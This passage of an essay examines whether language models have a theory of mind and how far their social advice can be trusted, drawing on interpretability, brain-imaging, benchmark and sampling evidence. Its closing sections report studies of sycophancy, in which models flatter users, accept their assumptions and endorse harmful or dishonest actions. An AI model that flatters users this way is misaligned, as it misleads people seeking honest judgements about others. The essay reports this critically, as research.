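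The heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29–35. To find heads that carry the answer, Sahin and colleagues used pairs of stories with different answers in which Alice was mistaken in both or in neither. Those heads were mostly in layers 36–46, and the two groups overlapped little. When a pair of stories differed in both respects, the sum of a head's two separate effects correlated at .98 with its combined effect across all 1,920 heads. The same division appeared in Google's Gemma-2-27B. The model therefore seems to work out whether Alice's belief still matches the world, and then to retrieve the old or the new location accordingly.

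Largely the same attention heads responded to this mismatch in all three kinds of prompt, which involved beliefs, Python lists and photographs. Across all the heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at .90 with the pattern for lists and at .76 with the pattern for photographs, and the patterns for lists and photographs correlated at .85.

A head can matter for two tasks but carry a different signal in each. To test for this, Sahin and colleagues also steered 22 of the mismatch heads with signals taken from one kind of prompt while the model answered another. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Raising one answer by 1 logit relative to another multiplies its odds against that answer by about 2.7. On belief prompts, signals from other belief prompts shifted the model towards the wrong location by 20.9 logits more than a random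 push of the same size. The corresponding shifts were 23.2 logits for signals from photograph prompts and 15.6 for signals from Python prompts.

The signals carried over less well in other directions. This table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of signals from the same kind of prompt.

| Prompts the model was answering | Signals from beliefs | Signals from photographs | Signals from Python |
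|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The three tasks evidently share a signal, but the 23% and 36% figures are low enough that each task could also have substantial components of its own. The .90 correlation suggests more similarity than these figures support.

How the later heads use the signal is less clear. Sahin and colleagues measured the average difference between false-belief and true-belief activations just before the last few layers, then added or subtracted four times that difference. Adding it to true-belief prompts made the later heads attend more to the truck's old location than to its current one, and the model then named the old location 31% of the time. Subtracting it from false-belief prompts moved their attention to the current location, but the model named that location only 5% of the time. The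 redirected attention explained some of the shift in the model's preferences, particularly on true-belief prompts. A false belief must also affect the answer in some other way, perhaps because earlier layers have already done some of the computation.

### No theory of minds, or a reusable part of one?

Sahin and colleagues think their results favour a general mechanism over memorised plots or circuitry specialised for beliefs. A sceptic could conclude that the model has no theory of mind, at least for these stories. It has a way of choosing between an old value and a new one, which it applies to people just as it does to lists. That mechanism includes nothing about what people want or how their beliefs lead them to act.

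Other studies fit this interpretation. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), that models with about 3 billion parameters use much the same internal switch for what someone believes, what a painting shows, what was true yesterday and what might have been, and that belief did not stand out from the others. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports that altering as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters can significantly change its theory-of-mind performance. These parameters affect how the model tracks the position of words, which it needs to do for almost any text.

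But the same results can also support the case for trust. "She drove away", "taken before the truck moved" and `.copy()` look unrelated, yet they all lead to a signal that changes the answer in a similar way. This signal resembles Whiten's intervening variable. If a model learns that a new cue means a person has missed an event, everything that follows from the signal should apply to that cue at once. A memorised plot would not allow this. As with the chimpanzees, the variable need not be strictly about minds to be useful.

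The steps before the signal appears therefore matter a great deal. The study doesn't show how the model determines, by about layer 29, that Alice didn't see the truck move. This would have to draw on knowledge about people, for example that someone who looks away misses things and that a phone call can tell them what they missed. Most of Ullman's alterations targeted this step. On this account, GPT-4 would have had trouble with transparent containers because it failed to connect the container's transparency to the signal, and even a perfectly general signal would not have helped.

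Steele and colleagues tested a very simple version of this step. Their stories state that Carol sees Anna paint a cup but doesn't see Ben repaint it. When the researchers swapped which painter Carol saw, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases. The model used this one explicit cue reliably, but people in real quarrels seldom say so plainly who noticed what.

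The comparison with photographs and lists could also miss mechanisms used only for reasoning about minds, because it is designed to find what the tasks share. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for differences instead. They used a method from brain research to find the units in 20 open-weight models that responded differently to stories about mental states than to matched controls, such as stories about outdated photographs. They then switched off these units, which made up at most 1% of the total.

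Some units in the models respond more to stories about minds than to stories about photographs. When researchers switched these units off, the models did worse on theory-of-mind tasks and on tasks that require working out what a speaker means, such as recognising irony. Performance fell slightly more than when the researchers switched off the same number of units that hadn't distinguished the two kinds of story. They found no clear loss on tests of general language ability. So the models make some use of these units when reasoning about minds. But switching them off did similar damage to the models' ability to keep track of objects and their states, which suggests that the units are not devoted to minds.

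### What the human brain does

Brain researchers have used the same comparison between beliefs and photographs since the early 2000s. People read short stories in a scanner, some about a person with a mistaken belief and some about a photograph that no longer matches the scene. According to *Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy*, a review of the field, two areas consistently respond more to the belief stories: the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and part of the prefrontal cortex near the midline. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* cites a pooled analysis of 73 imaging studies with 1,241 participants, in which both areas were active in all six kinds of task, from strategic games to reading expressions in people's eyes.

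The right temporoparietal junction also seems to respond when something unexpected draws a person's attention, which would make it less specialised. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) used higher-resolution scans and concluded, in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, that two neighbouring regions are involved, one for shifting attention and one for theory of mind.

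If people have a region specialised for minds and Qwen solves the same stories without one, that counts against computation matching, though a model can have a theory of mind in Muchovej and colleagues' sense without matching human computation. However, the human evidence is less clear than this contrast suggests. Arora, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, point out that an outdated photograph isn't false, because it shows where an ice cream van was when someone took the picture. But a signpost that still points to the lake after the van has gone to the town hall is wrong about where the van is, as a mistaken person would be.

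In two earlier experiments that Arora and colleagues review, the right parietal region responded more to false beliefs than to false signs. The left parietal region responded about equally to both, and less to photographs. The left region therefore seems to handle conflicting representations whether or not they belong to a mind.

That general machinery may be necessary for ordinary social life. *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage* (Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, 2016) describes two patients with damage almost entirely limited to the left temporoparietal junction. Both failed to take another person's belief into account unless someone explicitly asked what that person thought or would do. This is a small sample, but such damage is the nearest human equivalent to switching off part of a model. The patients' difficulty is a little like that of the language models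 that correctly identified that Mary hadn't seen the mould but didn't apply this to what she would do, although the patients could take beliefs into account when asked directly about someone's actions.

Arora and colleagues' objection applies to the Qwen experiments too. The copied Python list isn't false either, since it isn't meant to represent the current state of the original. The heads that Sahin and colleagues found may therefore signal "use the old value" rather than "this is mistaken". Testing the model on a story about a misleading signpost would help to distinguish these possibilities.

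The mismatch heads may not be the right counterpart to the right temporoparietal junction. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Branden Bio and colleagues, in which activity in that region reflected what a person believed but not whether the belief was true. The mismatch heads do almost the reverse, since they register that a representation is out of date but carry little information about its content. A fairer way to find a counterpart would be to look for activations that distinguish "Alice thinks the truck is on Elm Avenue" from "Alice thinks it is on Juniper Lane", and check whether the model uses them only for minds.

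### Desires and larger models

Most of these experiments concern beliefs about where something is or what it is like. Alice wants tacos in every version of the food-truck story, so the model never has to combine her desires with her beliefs, as a coherent theory of mind would. GPT-4o also inferred desires less consistently than other mental states between the stories about fruit and films.

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, are among the few who have looked for desires and intentions as well as beliefs. They tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on dialogues in which two people bargain over food, water and firewood. They had one copy of the model read the dialogue, then passed its activations from a given layer to a second copy, which answered questions about what each person believed, wanted and intended. Accuracy was highest with activations from the early layers, but still only about 40%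 for desires, 25% for beliefs and 15% for intentions.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models represent mental states mainly in their early layers. A simpler explanation is that the second copy works out the answers itself from the dialogue, because early activations have changed little from the dialogue's words. In the bargaining task, the second copy did about as well when given activations from the first layer as the unaltered model did.

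They then trained the early layers on correct answers about beliefs, desires and intentions, and used the resulting model to write the next line of a negotiation. People rated, from 0 to 1, how well Llama's lines took account of the other person's mind, and the average rose from 0.17 to 0.49. Training can evidently help a small model use mental states when it writes dialogue. The improvement doesn't show that the original model had a hidden ability, because the training supplied the correct answers.

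The stories are also much simpler than the ones that made stronger models fail. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates with one change in each, and have not tested whether the same heads matter in ExploreToM's more varied plots or for beliefs about beliefs. The old location always came first in their belief stories, so a head that responded to the first place mentioned would have looked the same as one that tracked the belief. Their Python prompts separated the two possibilities, and there the heads seemed to respond to whether the list was a copy, not to where the answer appeared in the text.

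The models studied are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Most had between 3 and 27 billion parameters, and the largest, Llama-3.1-405B, dates from 2024. Interventions require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't run them on GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5 unless the companies cooperate. In the main experiments on beliefs, the models also answered immediately, without writing out any reasoning. A reasoning model may first write that Alice drove away before the truck moved and then work from that sentence, so much of its belief tracking would happen in the text.

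## What a test score says about new social situations

Most people can't look inside the model they use, so they have only its test results and their own experience to go on. Someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot about a friend's silence can rely on how often it has been right in similar cases, or on what researchers know about the process that produces its answers. Muchovej and colleagues base their argument for trust on the second, because a theory of mind is a process that should carry over to new cases.

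Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. She learns little from the model's score of 95% on a diagnosis benchmark, because a model that relies on shortcuts could get the same score. She might look instead at how the model did with similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on what disease this one has, which is what she is asking. The chatbot user has the same difficulty, because whether to look at how the model did with hurt friends or with ill people depends on whether this friend is hurt or ill.

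### What 300 correct answers establish

If a model gets all 300 items in a random sample right, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the general version of this rule to surgeons: if a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

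The bound holds only for situations drawn at random from the same source as the test. It also requires the items to be independent, so 300 stories generated from three templates provide much less evidence than 300 separate situations.

Even a fair sample gives little information about its rarer cases. Suppose 15 of the 300 situations are of an unusual kind, and the model gets all 300 right. A model that fails 18% of unusual situations would still pass all 15 about one time in 20. The perfect score therefore supports an upper limit of 1% on the overall failure rate, but only 18% on the failure rate for unusual situations. To lower the second limit to 1% by random sampling, testers would need about 6,000 situations, about 300 of them unusual.

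An average can also hide a weakness that the test has already exposed. The figures in this table are invented.

| Situations | Share of the test | Accuracy | Expected errors in 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 95% | 99% | about 3 |
| Unusual | 5% | 60% | 6 |
| All | 100% | 97% | about 9 |

The model scores 97% on the test, but two-thirds of its errors come from unusual cases, which make up only a twentieth of the total. People tend to ask for help when someone's behaviour puzzles them, as a doctor might with a patient, so their requests probably include a larger share of unusual cases than the test does. If half of the requests were unusual, the same model would be right about 80% of the time.

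*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) notes that comparing doctors with a diagnostic program can give different results for the whole population, a local community, or patients with one disease. Similarly, a chatbot's record with quarrels in general may be a poor guide to its record with a particular kind of quarrel, for example between elderly siblings.

A track record can also stop applying when circumstances change. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, yet rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the care that made the prediction accurate. More samples from the same records would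 not have revealed this danger, but someone who knew why the network rated asthma patients as low risk could have seen it.

### Why an exam says more about a person

When a student answers thirty questions about game theory well, an examiner reasonably infers that the student understands the rest of the subject too. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways, and examiners choose questions that expose those few.

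Suppose people either understand what a haiku is or think its three lines should have five, eight and five syllables. One correct haiku, with five, seven and five syllables, is then enough to tell them apart, because only those who understand the form will accept it. But a program that accepts any three-line poem about autumn might also pass this test, and would then misjudge other poems in a way no examiner had planned for.

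Mancoridis and colleagues define these terms formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function that marks each relevant example or definition as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of them must be f*. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on a whole keystone set but differs from f* elsewhere. Exams designed for people are therefore valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do.

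The false-belief test depends on the assumption that whoever takes it is prone to the mistake it was designed to detect. A child who passes has probably outgrown the three-year-old's mistake of answering according to what is true rather than what the character believes, but a model may never have been prone to that mistake. The standard test also can't detect the opposite error, which o3-mini made when it attributed false beliefs to characters who had none.

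To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Published potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
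|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which a given player has a dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classification is twice the error rate, so that 1 corresponds to guessing. In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it answered that they do not.

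Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini less than 2%. DeepSeek R1 was nearly as consistent as o3-mini, yet it made errors when using concepts about as often as the other models did.

### Objections to the potemkin test

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that nothing proves that a definition is a keystone for people. It also criticises the doubling of the rates, but goes too far by halving all three. Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only where a guess would be right half the time.

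Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a harder exam, in which a model had to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly. Passing it predicted later success only slightly better than defining the concept alone did, so the results are less likely to depend on definitions being an easy exam. The researchers argue that people wouldn't fail as the models did, citing mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, but they didn't test any people on the tasks. The psychology items are especially open to doubt, because they came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts may disagree about which bias, if any, such a post shows.

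Queloz and Beckmann accept the results but reject the idea that the model's understanding is a false front. They think GPT-4o did know which words rhyme but didn't apply that knowledge when it wrote its line. They argue that the abilities to explain a task, do it and spot mistakes in it usually go together in people, but that separate mechanisms may support each one in a language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit, but when asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the one. Both methods work, but the model's explanation of one is no evidence that it uses that method. On this view, a model's good explanation of how hurt feelings lead to silence doesn't show that it will be good at predicting what a hurt friend does.

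The seven models are now old, but *CogGym* (2026) provides more recent evidence that models generalise differently from people. It reran human experiments on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. In one item, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to belong with them. Only two of the eleven people said yes, whereas every model said yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. The item comes from a selection of severe disagreements, so it isn't typical, and the models' rule is sensible. But anyone who expected the models to extend the pattern as people do would have been wrong.

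People sometimes get the right answer for an unintended reason too. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and models gave for visual puzzles. About 5% of people's correct rules (122 of 2,334) were not the ones the puzzles' designers intended. Models' unintended rules referred to objects much less often than their intended rules did, while people's unintended rules showed no such drop. An exam for people can still be useful if it allows a few familiar shortcuts, but the designers of a test for models don't know which shortcuts to guard against.

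### Evidence that carries further

If we can't list a model's likely misunderstandings in advance, we have to search for them with tests. Queloz and Beckmann suggest trying difficult new cases, changing the framing both in ways that should matter and in ways that shouldn't, and asking the model to use the same knowledge in different ways. These behavioural checks give only indirect evidence of how the model reaches its answers.

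New test cases help only if someone has checked that they are new. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from competitions held after each model's training data ended, and Ackerman searched public training text for phrases from the game of asking and telling. A model can't recall a poem written after its training data ended, but the poem may still closely resemble older ones.

Testers learn more from pairs of cases than from the same number of separate items if they count a pair as correct only when both answers are right. A model that always predicts a false belief gets half the questions right in a balanced set of true-belief and false-belief stories, but no pairs. Testers also need to include changes that shouldn't affect the answer, because a model that answered erratically would often change its answer when it should. Forward and reverse questions about the same case, like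 those Muchovej and colleagues put to GPT-4o, can then show whether a model's explanations of behaviour fit its predictions.

Published results should also include the worst setting or type of question alongside the average. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three fairly small open-weight models on SimpleToM, the stories about hidden facts such as mouldy chips. Llama-3.1-8B was almost always right about what the character was aware of, but usually got the other questions wrong. Its overall score of 51.5% could therefore be mistaken for guessing throughout. The table also shows results when the prompt included answered questions from similar stories.

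| Llama-3.1-8B | Predicting behaviour | Judging behaviour | All questions, including awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 28.9% | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| With answered examples | 66.0% | 14.0% | 59.8% |

The examples raised the model's average score by 8 points, while its score on its weakest ability fell by 12. Anyone who saw only the average would have concluded that the model had improved in every ability. Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each ability.

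The worst result should be read with care, because the lowest of many scores is partly bad luck. If a model is right 90% of the time in each of 20 settings and is tested on 15 items in each, there is about a two-thirds chance that it will score 73% or lower in at least one. Chance could explain much of the variation between places in the planning tasks for the same reason. Testers can run new items in the worst setting to see whether the weakness shows up again, which it usually won't if the low score was bad luck.

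### A check on a real request

A user can apply the same ideas on a small scale. Suppose the user has texted the silent friend an apology, expects to see her at a party on Saturday, and asks a chatbot how she is likely to behave. What she does should depend on whether she has seen the apology. The user can test whether the chatbot's predictions depend on it by writing four versions of the story:

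- The friend has read the text.
- The text went to a number the friend no longer uses.
- The apology is a note to an offended neighbour, who found it on his doormat.
- The user put the note through the door of a flat that the neighbour had already left.

Each version goes into two new conversations, with a different question in each. The first question asks for a prediction, and the second asks for the belief behind an action. Neither asks directly whether the person knows about the apology, because that would remind the model to consider it.

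| Question | If the apology arrived | If it went astray |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that she (or he) will mention my apology on Saturday? | Anything plausible | Close to 0 |
| On Saturday she (or he) says, "You never even said sorry." What does she (or he) probably believe? | The message wasn't a proper apology | No apology was ever made |

The model should give the same pattern of answers for the friend and the neighbour, but the probabilities can differ, since a close friend may be more willing to bring up an apology. Asking each question several times is worthwhile because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary.

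If the chatbot says the friend will probably thank the user for a text she never received, the user has little reason to trust its prediction for Saturday. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model that failed 31% of such questions would still get eight independent ones right about one time in 20. These eight are closely related, so passing them is weaker evidence still. The versions also state whether the apology arrived, whereas in life the user may know only that the message went unanswered. And a chatbot that correctly tracks who knows what may still misjudge how much the remark at dinner hurt.

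### Does the process matter at all?

Many people who build or use models would say they don't need a view about theory of mind to decide whether to trust a model's social judgements. If a model gives good answers consistently across a wide enough range of situations, they would trust it regardless of how it works. Queloz and Beckmann call this position indifferentism. They cite the philosopher Maya Krishnan and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini as examples, and say that people practise it more often than they defend it in print.

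A plausible account of a process can be a worse guide than careful counting of results, and medicine strongly supports this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer returns, and they kept removing more tissue than necessary until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. The same could be true of researchers' accounts of what happens inside a language model.

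The philosopher Juan Durán has developed the most careful version of the view. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that someone can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without seeing how it works inside, as long as the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. But he doesn't think a high score establishes reliability, because reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He describes it as a propensity to give true answers over an appropriate range of cases. Evidence for it includes technical performance, sound scientific practice in building the algorithm, and scrutiny by expert communities. His example is a network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Durán holds that this result doesn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal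 because of their face.

Sampling can supply some of the evidence this view needs. Suppose testers randomly pick 100 of the kinds of social situation that users bring to a chatbot, and test each kind thoroughly. If the model does well in all 100, the 3/n rule implies that it does badly in at most about 3% of all the kinds users bring. That would be a good reason to trust it in an untested kind, even if it worked like the lookup-table machine. So varied, steady success can, it seems, be enough to justify trust.

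Nobody has a complete list of social situations to sample from, and testers tend to choose kinds that are easy to write and mark. The situations also change, for instance as more people let chatbots draft messages that other chatbots then interpret. When a new situation is unlike those sampled, a user needs some reason to expect that the process behind the model's earlier successes will also work there. Evidence about that process can provide one.

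Even if researchers found a sound theory of mind inside a model, they would still have to test how far the model could use it. Queloz and Beckmann describe a small network trained on the routes of Manhattan taxis, which did much worse when researchers forced it to take frequent detours. Keyon Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had not recovered the true street map. Beckmann and two co-authors later found an accurate map in its activations, but on difficult routes the network failed to track the taxi's position on that map. A researcher who knew only about the map would have expected the network to handle the detours well.

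## Reliability when people ask models about other people

A test story usually states who saw what, and the person asking the question isn't a character in it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a friend supplies the whole account, appears in it, and often hopes for a particular answer. If the chatbot gets the friend wrong, it may have misread her, the user may have left out something important, or the chatbot may have read her well enough but told the user something more agreeable. Only a misreading is evidence against the chatbot's theory of mind, but trust in its answer also depends on whether the user supplied the relevant facts and whether the answer is honest.

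### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

A chatbot that gives advice has to keep track of what the user believes as well as what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, argued that researchers had focused on complex matters such as theory of mind and overlooked whether models can tell fact, belief and knowledge apart. Their test, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions. According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, Suzgun's team built it from 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history and medicine. Half were true, and the other half had a detail changed to make them false.

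In the relevant questions, a speaker says "I believe that", followed by one of these sentences, and the model has to confirm what the speaker believes, whether or not the sentence is true. James Zou, the senior researcher, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user says they believe that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The correct answer is 10%, but the model explains that this is a myth.

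The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025) covers 24 models. GPT-4o and models released after it correctly identified a false belief 95% of the time when it belonged to another person, but only 62.6% of the time when the speaker stated it as their own. GPT-4o's accuracy on first-person beliefs fell from 98.2% for true ones to 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

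Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the average drop from true beliefs to false ones for older and newer models.

| Whose belief | Drop in older models | Drop in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe that…" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| "Mary believes that…" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost closed the gap for Mary's beliefs but had barely narrowed it for the user's. A model that couldn't represent false beliefs would fail on both, so the problem seems to lie mainly in what the models say. They tended to correct the user's false belief instead of acknowledging it, but they had little reason to correct the user when the belief was Mary's. Dolan reports that the researchers suspect the cause is training that prioritizes factual accuracy and helpfulness.

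Zou draws the stronger conclusion that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user. The results give this some support, since a model with an abstract theory of mind should treat "I" and "Mary" alike. Testers could separate the two explanations by asking the model to report the belief rather than correct it, and seeing whether the gap closes.

Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B identified 94.2% of false first-person beliefs when the question was "Do I believe" something, but only 63.6% when it was "Do I really believe" it. Dolan takes this as a sign of superficial pattern matching. But someone who asks "Do I really believe that?" may be inviting doubt, so "really" arguably changes the question, as "should" did in MovieWorld.

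The habit of correcting users could do the most harm in teaching or medicine, where a helper needs to know exactly what someone has misunderstood. It is less of a danger when a user asks about a quarrel, because a model can't look up why a friend has gone quiet. Models more commonly agree with the user too readily in these cases.

### High scores on emotional and social tests

Models do very well on tests of how people feel and what to do about it. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, in December 2024 and January 2025. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores used for comparison come from the studies in which psychologists first validated the tests.

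| Test | What it asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion understanding | What someone in a short scene most likely feels | 78% | 60% |
| Blended emotions | Which two emotions fit a longer description | 85% | 67% |
| Emotion management | What someone in an unpleasant situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| All five tests | | 81% | 56% |

The other two tests concern workplace situations, such as how to respond to a colleague who cries because he has lost his job. Recall might explain some of the models' success, since the items for the three tests in the table are available online. Recall is less likely to explain their 86% average on the workplace test of regulating one's own emotions, because its items are under copyright.

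Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Raters found 88% of its 105 scenarios not very similar to any original, and the 467 people who took both versions found the two about equally difficult. Writing a plausible scenario with a defensible answer takes more than recognising an old scenario, so this is further evidence that the model had learned a good deal about emotions.

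The high marks are limited evidence, because a model could earn them by knowing what is typical and still be poor at noticing when someone is an exception. Depending on the test, the right answer comes from a theory of emotion, a theory of conflict management or a panel of experts. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the intended answer is presumably that Alfonso feels relieved, as most people in his position would. A user who asks about a particular friend wants to know what she feels, and she may not react as most people would.

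*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) used a test of teamwork with twelve awkward situations. For each one, the test-taker picks the best and the worst of four actions, which 109 experts had rated beforehand. The answer key was not public. Scores range from −24 to 24, and guessing averages 0. The human sample was 276 pilot applicants, who tend to do better on such tests than the general population.

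| Test-taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 |
| You.com's assistant | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT | 14.5 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 |
| Google Gemini | 13.9 |

Claude, Copilot and You.com's assistant did significantly better than the applicants, and the other two chatbots did about as well as the applicants. But in one of the twelve situations, none of the five chatbots picked the action the experts considered best in any of its ten attempts, although 59% of the applicants did. Gemini and You.com's assistant also sometimes chose the same action as the best in one attempt and the worst in another.

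Asking a second chatbot to check the first one's advice may help less than it seems to, because chatbots that make the same mistake will appear to confirm it. When the chatbots rated every action from 1 to 10, their ratings correlated with one another at .81 to .98 and with the experts' ratings at .78 to .87.

In all these tests, the scene contains the facts needed to answer, and there is no user to please. The tests therefore isolate social knowledge fairly well, and they show that even models from 2024 had plenty of it. They don't show whether that knowledge comes from a causal model of minds.

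Newer models still make mistakes about who knows what. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on a test in which several questions depend on the same piece of reasoning. The strict score requires a correct answer to every variant. GPT-4 had the best strict score in 2023, at 12.3. All four newer models scored above 60, and GPT-5.5 reached 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people. These mistakes come from misreading minds, or at least from losing track of what each person could know. People scored about the same on every variant, while models often got some right and others wrong.

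### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. Researchers first measured it with factual claims, for example by checking whether a model would accept that Nice is the capital of France. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to requests for personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. They define social sycophancy as protecting the user's self-image too much, either by approving of what the user has done or by not challenging it.

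One question in the study came from someone who wanted to stop overthinking when people don't text back. A human adviser suggested that the asker remember all the times they had been unable to reply at once, and assume that their friends were in the same situation. GPT-4o replied that the anxiety was understandable and that seeking reassurance was natural. The human answer offers another explanation for the friends' silence, while the quoted part of GPT-4o's answer deals only with the asker's feelings.

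Cheng and colleagues compared eight models with human advisers on 3,027 questions of this kind.

| What the reply does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges or makes gentle suggestions | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways to cope, not ways to change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

Some of this may be politeness or justified caution, since hedging is sensible when an adviser has heard only one side. The human replies also came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than what a friend would say. The last row matters most for judgements about other people. A user who asks how to approach a "difficult" colleague has already judged that colleague, and a reply that goes straight to tactics takes that judgement for granted.

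*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what users had done or planned to do. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) dates the tests to March–August 2025 and lists the models, which include GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper gives the models' rate as 48% higher, which its chart presents as a difference in percentage points. That would put the models' rate at about 87%.

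These rates count only replies that took a clear position, about 885 of 3,027 for a typical model.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. This is not clear evidence of sycophancy, because the models had to choose between two verdicts and guessing would have produced about the same figure. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as claiming to have sent documents that were never sent. Excessive approval is a more plausible explanation here, since few models would fail to recognise such a lie.

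Missing facts can't explain why the models disagreed with the Reddit forum, because its members read the same one-sided posts and still found fault with the people who wrote them.

Some evidence suggests that models can consider the other person's side when prompted. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that making a model begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. The phrase adds no information about anyone in the story, so the model must already have had what it needed to criticise the user. But the phrase might also make the model criticise users who did nothing wrong. In their earlier study, Cheng and colleagues found that neither prompts nor further training easily removed some kinds of social sycophancy.

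A model could correctly work out that a user's silent friend is hurt, and has reason to be, and still tell the user that the friend is overreacting. Such sycophancy makes the model's answer a worse guide to the friend, but it isn't evidence for or against a theory of mind. Flattery could depend on a theory of mind, because a good flatterer has to judge what the listener wants to hear, but a model could also approve of whatever the user has done without any insight.

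Suppose a user is equally likely to be right or wrong about a quarrel. Suppose also that the chatbot approves 51% of the time when the user is wrong, as on the Reddit posts, and 90% of the time when the user is right (an invented figure). By Bayes' rule, the chatbot's approval raises the probability that the user is right from 50% to only about 64%. Its disapproval lowers that probability to about 17%, so criticism from a chatbot that usually agrees deserves more attention than its praise.

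A user can test for this by opening a new conversation and giving the same facts from the friend's point of view, as if the friend were asking for advice. If the chatbot sides with the narrator both times, its verdict depends on who is asking. If the verdict stays the same, the chatbot has passed this check, but it may still lack a fact that only the friend knows.

### What agreement does to people

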